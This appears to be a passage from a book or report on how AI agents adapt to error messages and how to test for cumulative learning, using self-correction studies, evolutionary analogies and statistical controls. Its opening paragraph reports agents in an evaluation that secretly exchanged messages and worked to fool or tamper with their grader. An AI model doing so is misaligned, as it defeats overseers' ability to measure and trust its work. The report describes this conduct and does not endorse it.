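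Some direct evidence suggests that AI systems are not always indifferent to reward. The versions of o3 with more reinforcement learning sided with their grader more often. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents received cybersecurity tasks and found a way to exchange messages. According to an independent investigation, much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. But the agents may have treated high grades only as a means to something else, and the investigation did not establish how they acquired this behavior.

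## Adapting within an episode

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's weights between episodes, but an agent can also adapt within an episode by reading an error message, which leaves its weights unchanged.

### What an error message changes

Let θ be the model's weights and c the context so far. The model chooses its next action a with probability π_θ(a | c). When the leap-year patch fails, the harness appends the test output e, and the probability becomes π_θ(a | c, e). A language model computes every new token from the text before it, so the message "expected false for 1900" can affect each token of the next patch. Suppose the model counts every fourth year as a leap year in 70% of attempts without the message and in 5% with it. If the harness removes the failed patch and the message from the context, the rate returns to 70%.

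The term "in-context learning" became common in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which could pick up a task such as unscrambling words from a few examples in its prompt. Test results during an episode affect a model in the same way as those examples. The effect can end before a long episode does, because many harnesses shorten the transcript when it no longer fits in the context window.

### Three reasons why a second attempt succeeds

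When an agent fails a test, reads the output and then passes, the output may have contained information it lacked. Suppose the booking program has to match an old spreadsheet that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, as Microsoft Excel does. If the bug report leaves this out, the agent can discover it only from the failed test. In the original example, though, the model almost certainly knew the rule for century years and had failed to apply it, so the output served as a reminder. Or perhaps the model would have written a correct patch on its second try even without the output.

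One success can't show which explanation is right. Researchers have to run the second attempt many times and change what the model sees.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The message contained a fact the model lacked | Replace it with a similar message that omits the fact | Success becomes less common |
| The message made the model use what it already knew | Prompt it to check its work, without adding any facts | Success rises about as much as with the full message |
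| The model got lucky on another sample | Remove the failed attempt and start again from the original context | Success is about as common as with the message |

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compared retries with and without feedback on 378 short Python tasks. When a small coding model's first program failed, it got up to eight more attempts. In one condition, it saw only the original task each time. In the other three, it also saw its failed program with either a simple notice that the program was wrong, the real test output, or that output and an instruction to explain the fault before rewriting.

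| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only, no retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and an instruction to explain | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

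Showing the smallest model its failed program and the test output seems to raise its score by 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but lowers its score by 6.1 points compared with the same number of fresh attempts. Verma attributes the drop to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

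Verma could not detect any advantage of the test output over the bare notice. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, did find a difference, using even smaller models and 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Models that saw their failed code with facts from the tests solved 26 cases, 15 more than models that saw the code with generic filler of the same shape. But models that made fresh attempts also solved 26. The facts apparently only offset the harm from showing the failed code, and a small separate sample pointed the other way.

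These results probably don't carry over to the strongest agents. Across six configurations in Verma's experiments, the drop in performance from seeing a failed program shrank from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the best, because a better model's failed program is a better starting point.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much the content of feedback matters. The researchers planted errors in good answers, then asked models to improve them. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes every account because its condition has been removed. With no feedback, the small model Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors. It fixed 60% when told only that a problem existed, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. For the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, the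 figures were 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%.

Telling a model only that a problem exists gives it almost no information about the error, so Qwen3-8B's first gain of about ten points must have come mostly from knowledge it already had. Its further gain of 21 points depended on the content of the feedback. Gemini needed much less help because it could find most of the errors itself.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested for unused knowledge more directly by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. If a model corrects the error only when it seems to be the user's, it can't be lacking the knowledge. Tsui calls the shortfall a blind spot and defines it as

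1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer 21% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although the word contains no information about the problem.

Tsui's 14 models were not trained for long step-by-step reasoning. Their training data contained very few examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake, while data for reasoning models contains many. The planted errors were also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Most of these natural errors may therefore have come from gaps in knowledge, which a reminder can't fill.

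### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

In 2023, methods such as Self-Refine seemed to show that a language model could improve its answers by criticizing them. Jie Huang and colleagues disputed this later that year in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Without outside feedback, the models they tested often failed to improve on reasoning problems and sometimes got worse. They also found that some earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

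Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and when it reviews its work it fixes 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy falls to 60 − 6 + 4 = 58%. If the researchers ask it to review only the wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 64%, but only because they have told it which ones to change. In general, if a is the initial accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and b the share of right answers that it spoils, a review changes accuracy by

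(1 − a)f − ab

A model that initially gets 90% of answers right must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones for the review to improve its accuracy.

Newer models can meet this condition when answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on reviewing their own work without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Accuracy rose from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The review turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

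The gains were smaller and less reliable elsewhere. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues didn't compare a review with a second independent attempt, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from criticism rather than extra work on the problem.

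*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) offers some evidence that criticism helps small models beyond the effect of generating more text. Adding an explicit critique before each revision raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On a competition set of 30 problems, the score rose from 0% to 6.7%, a gain of only two problems.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can't supply a fact it doesn't have by criticizing itself. It may also fail to recognize the right correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions by the smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose the fixed version 88% of the time for errors it could repair unaided, but 72% for errors it could repair only with feedback. An agent that judges its own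 revisions is therefore less reliable on the errors it can't repair without feedback.

Outside feedback helps more, but models don't always use it fully. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten tries at each problem. After every wrong answer, another model that had the correct answer, and often the full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of a set of competition mathematics problems with these explanations, compared with 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. Most improvement came in the first two to four tries, and no model reached the accuracy it could have achieved by using all the feedback. The best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained 15% to 25% below that level on the competition problems.

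Models also tended to repeat one or two wrong choices on multiple-choice questions. A model that crossed off each rejected option would solve any four-option question by the fourth try. Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations, such as overconfidence and familiarity with the subject, but didn't find the cause.

False feedback causes the opposite problem. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that was always told its answer was wrong, even when it was right. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. It treated the message as an instruction to change its answer.

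*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guidance helps agents that run into trouble in the middle of a longer task. It copied 200 such situations, for example an agent repeating the same search, and continued each one twice, once with guidance from a monitoring system and once without. Some of the guidance was based on earlier recoveries. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without. The guided copy finished with a higher score in 74 pairs and a lower one in 25. The monitoring system itself judged whether an agent had recovered, but people who reviewed a sample agreed with it about 82% of the time.

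The timing of this help mattered. When Ji and colleagues removed the step that checked whether an agent needed help, its average score on a shopping task fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 it scored with no help.

### How a slow process can produce a fast learner

An agent can use an error message within seconds only because training, a much slower process, gave it weights that respond to error messages. Biologists have studied a similar relationship between evolution and learning since the 1890s, when the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that what animals learn can influence how their species evolves, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. This is now called the Baldwin effect.

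Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism had 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations was useful. Nineteen correct settings gave no more advantage than none, so selection alone could not approach the right combination gradually, as with Cziko's thief and the bank card.

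Each of the 20 connections had a gene that fixed it correctly, fixed it wrongly or left it open to learning. At the start, on average, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were open. During its life, an organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open settings. One wrong gene made success impossible, and only about three organisms in a thousand began with no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). But an organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones had 1,024 combinations to search, so 1,000 guesses gave it a 62% chance of finding the right one.

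An organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

1 + 19n/1000

where n was the number of guesses it had left when it succeeded. One that never succeeded scored 1, one that succeeded halfway through its life scored 10.5, and one born with the right combination scored 20. Each additional correct gene halved the number of combinations to search, so organisms that were closer to the solution now had more offspring. Learning had supplied the partial credit that was missing.

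Selection over 50 generations in a population of 1,000 eliminated the wrong genes and made the correct ones much more common. Many connections stayed open, so the organisms still had to learn part of the answer, but they learned it quickly. An organism with five open connections needs about 32 guesses on average and still scores about 19.4, so being born with the full answer would give it little further advantage.

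In 2026, researchers tested a related idea on artificial neural networks. They briefly trained every network in each generation by gradient descent, then selected the ones that did best. Each offspring inherited its parent's weights from before training, with small random changes, so nothing the parent had learned was passed on. In one task, the networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly and sing. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks did no better before training than at the start, but with training they reached the target accuracy in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

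The researchers tested the networks on the same facts the networks had evolved to learn, so this doesn't show that they had become better at learning in general. Evolution also used about 40 million passes, with 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network, to save fewer than 1,500. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps and untrained ones for about 7, while networks trained in the ordinary way reached the maximum of 1,000. The evolved networks' choices of direction resembled those of the successful networks, but the researchers reported no faster learning on this task.

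These networks still had to change their weights to learn, but in meta-reinforcement learning a network can adapt with its weights fixed. Two groups introduced the modern form in 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues in *Learning to reinforcement learn* and Yan Duan and colleagues in *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train a network on many related tasks and give it its previous actions and rewards as inputs. The network uses an internal memory to adapt during a task, and the program clears this memory before the next one.

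For example, suppose one of two slot machines pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and they swap places at random between episodes. The weights can't store which machine is better, because each is better in about half of the episodes. A network that always picks the same machine wins 50% of its plays on average. But training can reinforce a rule such as "stay after a win and switch after a loss". A network that follows this rule wins half of its first plays, but from the second play onward it plays the better machine 90% of the time and wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of plays. Training produces the rule through slow changes to the weights, and the network then uses it in each episode to learn which machine is better.

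Pretraining may have a similar effect on language models. Documents often introduce a name, a pattern or a rule early and use it later, so a model that learns from the beginning of a text predicts the rest of it better. Reinforcement learning on tasks with error messages can then reward the model for using those messages well.

### Learning in context compared with changing the weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compared fast and slow adaptation on the same tasks. The agents used the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of tasks: 22 bugs in a Python library, 21 file-management jobs through the interfaces of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty queries to a financial database.

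An agent worked through one setting's tasks in random order, making 16 parallel attempts at each. The team scored these attempts, let the agent adapt to the results, and then gave it one or two more rounds on the same task but did not score those rounds. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with new ones, not how well an agent recovered from a failure on the same task. The harness carried full transcripts of earlier attempts into the context of later ones, so the experience outlasted a single episode even though the model used it through in-context learning.

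The agents that changed their weights used either GRPO or self-distillation. In self-distillation, a copy of the model sees extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same task, and the original model learns to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing that information. The agents that adapted in context kept one successful transcript per task until they ran out of space. The table gives average success rates over five task orders.

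| Adaptation | Python bugs | File jobs | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

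Context alone raised the average by about 21 points, compared with 8 for GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to context raised it by a further 2 points, or by up to 6 with other rules for choosing transcripts. GRPO may do relatively better when there are more tasks to learn from, since it slightly outperformed context on the database, which had twice as many tasks as the other settings.

Most of the benefit did not depend on keeping failed attempts. When the harness instead kept the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, the average for context alone fell from 49.4% to 43.5%. This rule could also keep two transcripts per task, which filled the space sooner, so the failures may not explain the whole drop. On the Python bugs, however, keeping failed attempts helped slightly.

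Agents with earlier transcripts finished in fewer steps, partly because they no longer had to look up how the apps worked or search the same code again. But they also skipped checks that the new task required. On the database, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries, and both correct and wrong submissions became more common.

One file-management task asked the agent to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the shares of the other three. In one attempt, an agent with earlier transcripts requested $31.25 from each and submitted immediately. An agent that had also trained with GRPO calculated $119 / 4 = $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. The second agent succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for the first. Across the four settings, adding GRPO generally restored such checks while keeping the savings on repeated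 lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't force agents to make or skip the checks, so they can't tell how much the checks contributed to the improvement.

The team also took final agents that had adapted through both transcripts and weight changes, and removed one or the other. On Python bugs that one agent had already met, it succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both, 32.1% with only the new weights and 23.6% with only the transcripts. On the file jobs, by contrast, the new weights alone did worse than the original model, while the transcripts alone preserved most of the full agent's performance. Deleting the transcripts would therefore have erased almost everything this agent had learned about the file jobs.

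## What would show cumulative learning across failed attempts

Learning is cumulative only if improvement depends on what earlier attempts left behind and later gains build on earlier ones. If an agent does worse after someone deletes its saved transcripts, it had learned something from them, but it may have learned all of it from the first few tasks. In the leap-year case, one useful note about century years would count as learning. Cumulative learning would start if the agent then used the note to write a tool for testing date calculations, and used the tool to find errors it couldn't have found before.

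This definition gives six conditions, and an agent can fail any of them.

| Condition | How the leap-year agent could fail it | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Something persists | The harness discards the note | Check what later episodes load |
| Removing it removes the gain | The agent handles 1900 just as well without the note | Erase the memory |
| Its content matters | Any text of that length, or any extra computing, helps as much | Substitute another task's memory; match the budget |
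| The gain carries over to new instances | The agent repeats its saved patch but gets a different calendar program wrong | Test on held-out tasks |
| Later gains depend on earlier ones | The agent would have found its tenth lesson without the other nine | Restart from an earlier round |
| The gain survives a fresh test | The agent had a lucky run | Test it again |

If an agent wrote ten unrelated notes that each prevented one bug, its score would rise steadily. This would not meet the condition that later gains depend on earlier ones, because the agent could have learned each note without the others.

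### The ratchet in human culture

Researchers who study human culture have a similar criterion. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared culture to a ratchet, which holds its position after each turn. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that cumulative culture needs stable transmission as well as invention. If nobody passes an improvement on, someone has to invent it again.

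Alex Mesoudi and Alex Thornton set out criteria in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018): someone changes a behavior, others learn the new version from them, it works better than the old one, and these steps repeat so that performance keeps rising. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) builds the same cycle into a training loop for language models, in which other models must unanimously approve a solution before it enters a shared memory.

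Psychologists test for cumulative learning with transmission chains. In an experiment that Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen published in 2008, people joined a chain one at a time to build paper airplanes, and each newcomer could watch earlier participants before building. Planes made late in a chain generally flew farther than early ones, and practice couldn't explain this because the builders kept changing. Planes also resembled others from the same chain more than planes from other chains, as we would expect if builders copied earlier designs.

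An agent with fixed weights suits this kind of experiment well. Each episode is in effect a new participant, identical to the others, that gets information about earlier attempts only through the harness.

A chain of agents can pass on and change something without improving it. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes 50 agents that passed a story along a line. In some phases the agents copied the story exactly, and in others they altered it. The word "magic" survived almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared after a few generations. These preliminary results don't show cumulative improvement, because they include no measure of whether the story got better.

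*GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to showing cumulative learning. Groups of agents invented languages, and new agents could learn some of them. Some of these learners could not have built a language alone, which matters because some researchers on human culture count a behavior as cumulative only if no individual could have invented it unaided. But a ratchet would also require later generations to improve the language.

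How much does a ratchet have to hold? Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, answer this with a simple model. An attempt has many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each component, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or makes a new one, whose quality is a random number between 0 and 1. If the best available version has quality x*, the probability of making a new one is

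p = (1 − x*)^α

where α sets how readily the applicant leaves a good version alone. When k is below 1/α, the applicant keeps losing good versions and quality soon stops rising. With α = 0.4, for example, the threshold is 2.5. An applicant who looks back two attempts stagnates, one who looks back three keeps improving, and one who looks back four improves at the same long-run rate as someone who remembers everything. Nobody in this model works out why an attempt failed. Random changes are enough for cumulative improvement if the applicant keeps the good ones for long enough.

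### What repetition achieves by itself

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on every attempt and carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. Its chance of at least one success is 19% after two attempts, 41% after five and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, after ten. A graph of the tasks solved so far would still climb at every step, and it could never fall because a solved task stays on the list.

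The resampling baseline is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in a set number of independent attempts, without any memory of earlier ones. If that baseline is 65% for ten attempts and an agent with a memory solves 75%, the memory accounts for ten points. *Hippo* (2026), which introduces its own memory system, requires a self-evolving method to beat direct retries that get the same feedback and are judged by the same definition of success. On four websites, the paper's agent without a memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts.

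The two agents also need equal budgets, which cover more than the number of attempts. *Hippo* found that just allowing more steps per attempt raised success slightly. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) compares a learning loop with plain retries at equal numbers of task runs, but doesn't count the computing the loop uses for reflection and training. A stricter comparison would let the plain agent use that much computing for extra attempts. If the learning agent can use a test to check whether it has succeeded, the same test should be used to pick out the plain agent's successful attempts, so that both get the same feedback.

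However, an agent that solves a task by resampling, say on its tenth independent attempt, is no better prepared when the task comes back. A learning method that only matches resampling on current tasks could still be useful if it improves first attempts at later ones, so an experiment should measure performance on current tasks and on first attempts at later tasks.

### Why learning can look like decline

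In many experiments, the agent stops attempting a task once it solves it, so later attempts include only the unsolved tasks, which tend to be harder. This survivorship bias can hide learning, because the success rate can fall from one attempt to the next even if the agent is improving.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of half its tasks and a 2% chance of solving each of the others. It solves 26% of them on the first attempt, which leaves 25 easy tasks and 49 hard ones out of every 100. On the second attempt it solves an average of 12.5 easy tasks and about one hard task, or 18% of the 74 that were left. On the third attempt its success rate falls to 12%, even though its chance of solving any given task hasn't changed.

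Suppose the agent learns enough from its first failure to raise its chance of success on every task by a fifth, from 50% to 60% and from 2% to 2.4%. Its success rate on the second attempt would be 22%, still lower than on the first.

In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to five attempts at each of 100 questions, with no memory of its earlier failures. It solved 36 on the first attempt and 14 more over the next four. If it had had a 36% chance of solving any question on each attempt, it would have solved about 53 of the remaining 64 in those four attempts. Most of those 64 were evidently much harder for this agent than the average question.

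One remedy is to give every task the same number of attempts, even after the agent has solved it. Another is to compare how many tasks the learning agent and the baseline have solved after the same number of attempts. Bai and colleagues also started both agents from the same first attempt, so that neither could get ahead through a lucky first attempt.

Studying only the attempts that ended well causes the opposite error. Yin and colleagues examined repeated grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, repeated startups and repeated attacks by terrorist organizations. The last attempt in a streak that ends in success is a success by definition, so it isn't evidence of learning. They therefore compared the first attempt with the second-to-last, both of which failed. By their measures, the later failures were better, although the evidence for startups was borderline. Independent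 attempts with a fixed chance of success wouldn't produce this pattern.

But those who never succeeded showed no significant improvement between their first and second attempts. A study of only the eventual winners would have suggested that everyone learns from failure. A developer creates the same misleading impression by publishing transcripts only from runs in which the agent recovered.

### Lucky scores

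Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an agent that are all equally good. Each would solve 50% of tasks in the long run, but the score on any one test varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the highest of ten such scores is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 56% and look 6 points better than it is. With 100 versions, the winner would look about 10 points better than it is.

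Noise of this size is common. On a test of 100 tasks, each of which the agent solves half the time, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points.

A system that revises an agent over many rounds can choose a version that scored well by luck each time, so the recorded score rises while the agent's ability stays the same. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) retested every version from 16 such runs on the tasks that the system had used to choose it. The gains recorded during the runs had grown to between 6.9 and 9.0 points, but on retesting they were between −3.2 and +0.4.

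Researchers can correct for this by choosing the winner with one set of runs and measuring it with another. If that takes too many runs, they can calculate how much improvement luck alone would produce. Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills and estimated how well the best skill for each task would do. The average success rate rose from 49.2% with one random skill to 61.8% with the best of 100. When they repeated the calculation for 100 imaginary skills of identical quality, most of the rise still appeared, and the real skills ended only about 3.3 points higher. The real skills differed in quality, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

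An agent's best attempt is misleading for the same reason. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play new text games five or ten times each. One agent, running Claude Opus 5, kept no memory between attempts. Its average score was 36.6, but the average of its best scores was 53.4. Anyone comparing the two would have seen a gain of about 17 points, even though the agent couldn't learn from one attempt to the next.

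### How many runs a comparison needs

Two kinds of chance affect a learning agent's score. Evaluation noise, with variance σ², is the variation in score when researchers test the same finished agent repeatedly. Run-to-run variance, τ², arises because the same learning method produces a better agent in some runs than in others. For example, a lucky early success may lead the agent to write a useful note that influences all its later attempts.

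To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods, the number of independent runs needed for each method is

N ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

With the usual choices, z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the difference and the total standard deviation are both 4 points, then N is 2 × (2.80 / 4)² × 16, or 16 runs per method after rounding up. Detecting a 2-point difference would take 63 runs per method, because halving the difference quadruples N before rounding.

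Testing each finished agent several times reduces only the evaluation noise. Suppose differences between runs account for 9 of the total variance of 16, and evaluation noise accounts for the other 7. Testing each agent eight times would cut the 7 to less than 1 and reduce the number of runs needed from 16 to 10. No amount of retesting could reduce that number below 9, so researchers have to repeat the learning process itself.

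Published comparisons rarely repeat the learning run. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one learning run. By their measurements, detecting a 3.4-point lead takes about 5 runs per method on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on a benchmark of terminal tasks.

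Adding a memory can make results less predictable. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents three times with memory and three times without. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but it should increase when early accidents affect later memories.

### Erasing and replacing the memory

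Erasing everything an agent has saved shows whether its gain depends on that memory. If the weights are frozen and only the memory persisted, erasing it restores the starting agent. The comparison can still reveal a gain from another source. For example, if the company that runs the model updated it halfway through the experiment, the agent would improve even with an empty memory.

Erasing the memory also shortens the context, which may affect the agent in other ways. A better test of content is to replace the memory with one of the same length from another task. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, tried both with a small model they had trained to keep notes in files during long tasks. They changed the files when the harness first cleared the model's context. Blank files lowered average success by 14.1 points and another task's files lowered it by 11.5,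 so irrelevant notes were only slightly better than none. The files lasted for a single episode, so the experiment doesn't show learning across episodes, but the same method would work for longer-lasting memory.

Researchers can also use a placebo. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examines how stored facts about a user change which news outlets an agent cites. Its placebo was an irrelevant memory about a houseplant, which had no detectable effect on any of five measures across six models. Two individual models seemed to react, one by citing right-leaning outlets 20 points more often, but six models and five measures make 30 comparisons, so one or two results this unusual would be expected by chance.

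An agent may also have a lesson in its context and ignore it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports experiments that altered stored experience for 13 models. Changes to raw records consistently affected what the agents did, but the agents often disregarded or misread condensed lessons. A sensible lesson in an agent's memory therefore does not show that the agent uses it.

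### New instances and new orders

An agent that has saved a working patch for a date bug can submit it again without having learned anything about handling dates. To rule this out, researchers test the agent on tasks that played no part in the learning. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues divided 89 terminal tasks into 45 for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best revision and 34 for the final test. On those 34, the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

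An agent that succeeds on new tasks may be using a rule its language model learned in pretraining, as with leap years, rather than one it learned from its attempts. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 20 games with unfamiliar or perverse rules. In one, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. Half of the games stay the same each time. In the other half, the characters, objects or layout change but the rules don't, so memorizing a winning sequence of moves helps little.

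The measure of learning was the average score in the last few games minus the average in the first few. For agents that carried nothing over from one game to the next, this should be about zero. It was +0.3 with Kimi K3 but −5.1 with Claude Opus 5. So scores can change by about five points without any learning, and a gain of similar size may not be evidence of learning either.

The order of tasks can also create or hide a trend. Ye and colleagues found that two sections of a common web benchmark start with easy tasks and end with hard ones. An agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of the later ones. An agent could therefore learn steadily on this sequence and still appear to decline. If the order were reversed, an agent that learned nothing would appear to improve.

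The order of tasks can also affect what an agent learns. With one memory method, agents scored 1.5 points above the baseline when tasks came in the usual order, but 4.5 points below it when Ye and colleagues shuffled them. The easier tasks at the start of the usual order may have worked as a curriculum, which users of a real product are unlikely to provide.

### Whether later gains need earlier ones

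Suppose an agent writes a tool for reading logs in its first round and a note about rare errors in its second. It solves 20% of tasks with neither, 30% with the tool alone, 20% with the note alone and 50% with both. The note adds 20 percentage points if the agent has the tool and none if it doesn't. If the note had added 10 points in both cases, the gains from the two lessons would have been additive.

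This comparison can miss cases where the agent needed the tool to write a note, but the note works without it. In the booking program, for example, an agent that always fails at 1900 may never reach a later test that exposes a different bug. To check for this kind of dependence, researchers can restart the agent from an earlier round, giving one copy everything from the first five rounds and another an empty memory. Both then continue with the same new tasks and budget. If the first copy improves more from there, its earlier gains helped it make later ones.

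In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran part of such a test. They used three methods to revise an agent on 12 hard terminal tasks, tested the revised agents on those tasks plus 10 new ones, then ran a second phase of revision on all 22. A method passes if its first revisions help with the new tasks and its second phase brings further improvement. Only the method from their own company, RELAI, met both conditions, with a success rate on the 22 tasks of 72.7% after the first phase and 77.3% after the second.

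Each agent attempted each task twice, so this last gain is the difference between 32 and 34 successes out of 44, which could easily be luck. Also, no agent began the second phase from scratch, so we can't tell whether that phase built on the first or would have worked equally well alone.

### Learning before the first success

Another test uses only failed attempts. If every attempt so far has scored 0, GRPO and selection have no basis for favoring one over another. An agent that still improves must be using more than the scores, such as error messages or a record of what it tried.

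A record of failed attempts can help even without any insight. If one of ten keys fits a lock, a person who picks at random each time has a 65% chance of opening it within ten tries, while a person who sets each failed key aside is certain to. The second person's chance on the next try rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9, then 1 in 8, even though every failed attempt received the same score. To show that an agent has learned something more general, researchers would have to test it on a different task.

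In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four reinforcement-learning methods used only scores to train a model on a task that it never solved. All four ended with a success rate of zero, and running two of them for about five times as long made no difference. In a version of the task where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, it learned to solve the task with every method.

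A model can learn from error messages even when all its attempts so far have failed. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave a model programming problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. After each batch of failures, they updated the model's weights by self-distillation, training it to match the predictions of a copy of itself that could see the test output. Within 2,750 attempts, this method found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the original model and 35.6% for attempts with earlier feedback in the context.

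On most of the hard problems, the original model never succeeded when given feedback from just one attempt. It solved them only after many updates, which suggests that small improvements built on one another. But the hardest group had only nine problems, so the lead over independent attempts amounts to about one problem. The comparison also excluded every problem that no method solved.

A test for cumulative learning also needs a resampling baseline. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time, without learning between attempts, will fail eight times in a row in 43% of cases, and its ninth attempt will still have a 10% chance of success. A success after eight failures is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned from them.

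### A protocol

A team with a coding agent that writes notes for itself could combine these controls as follows.

1. Choose tasks whose rules the model can't already know, such as jobs in a newly written software library. Use 100 for practice and keep 200 for testing.
2. Freeze the weights and the grader. Decide in advance that the main measure will be the share of test tasks that the agent solves on its first attempt.
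3. Let the agent practice in ten rounds of ten tasks, in random order, with four attempts at every task even if it succeeds earlier. Save copies of its memory after rounds 5 and 10.
4. Give a second agent the same tasks and the same total computing, but carry nothing over between its attempts. Compare how many practice tasks the two agents solve.
5. Start a third agent with an empty memory at round 6, and let it practice on the last five rounds only.
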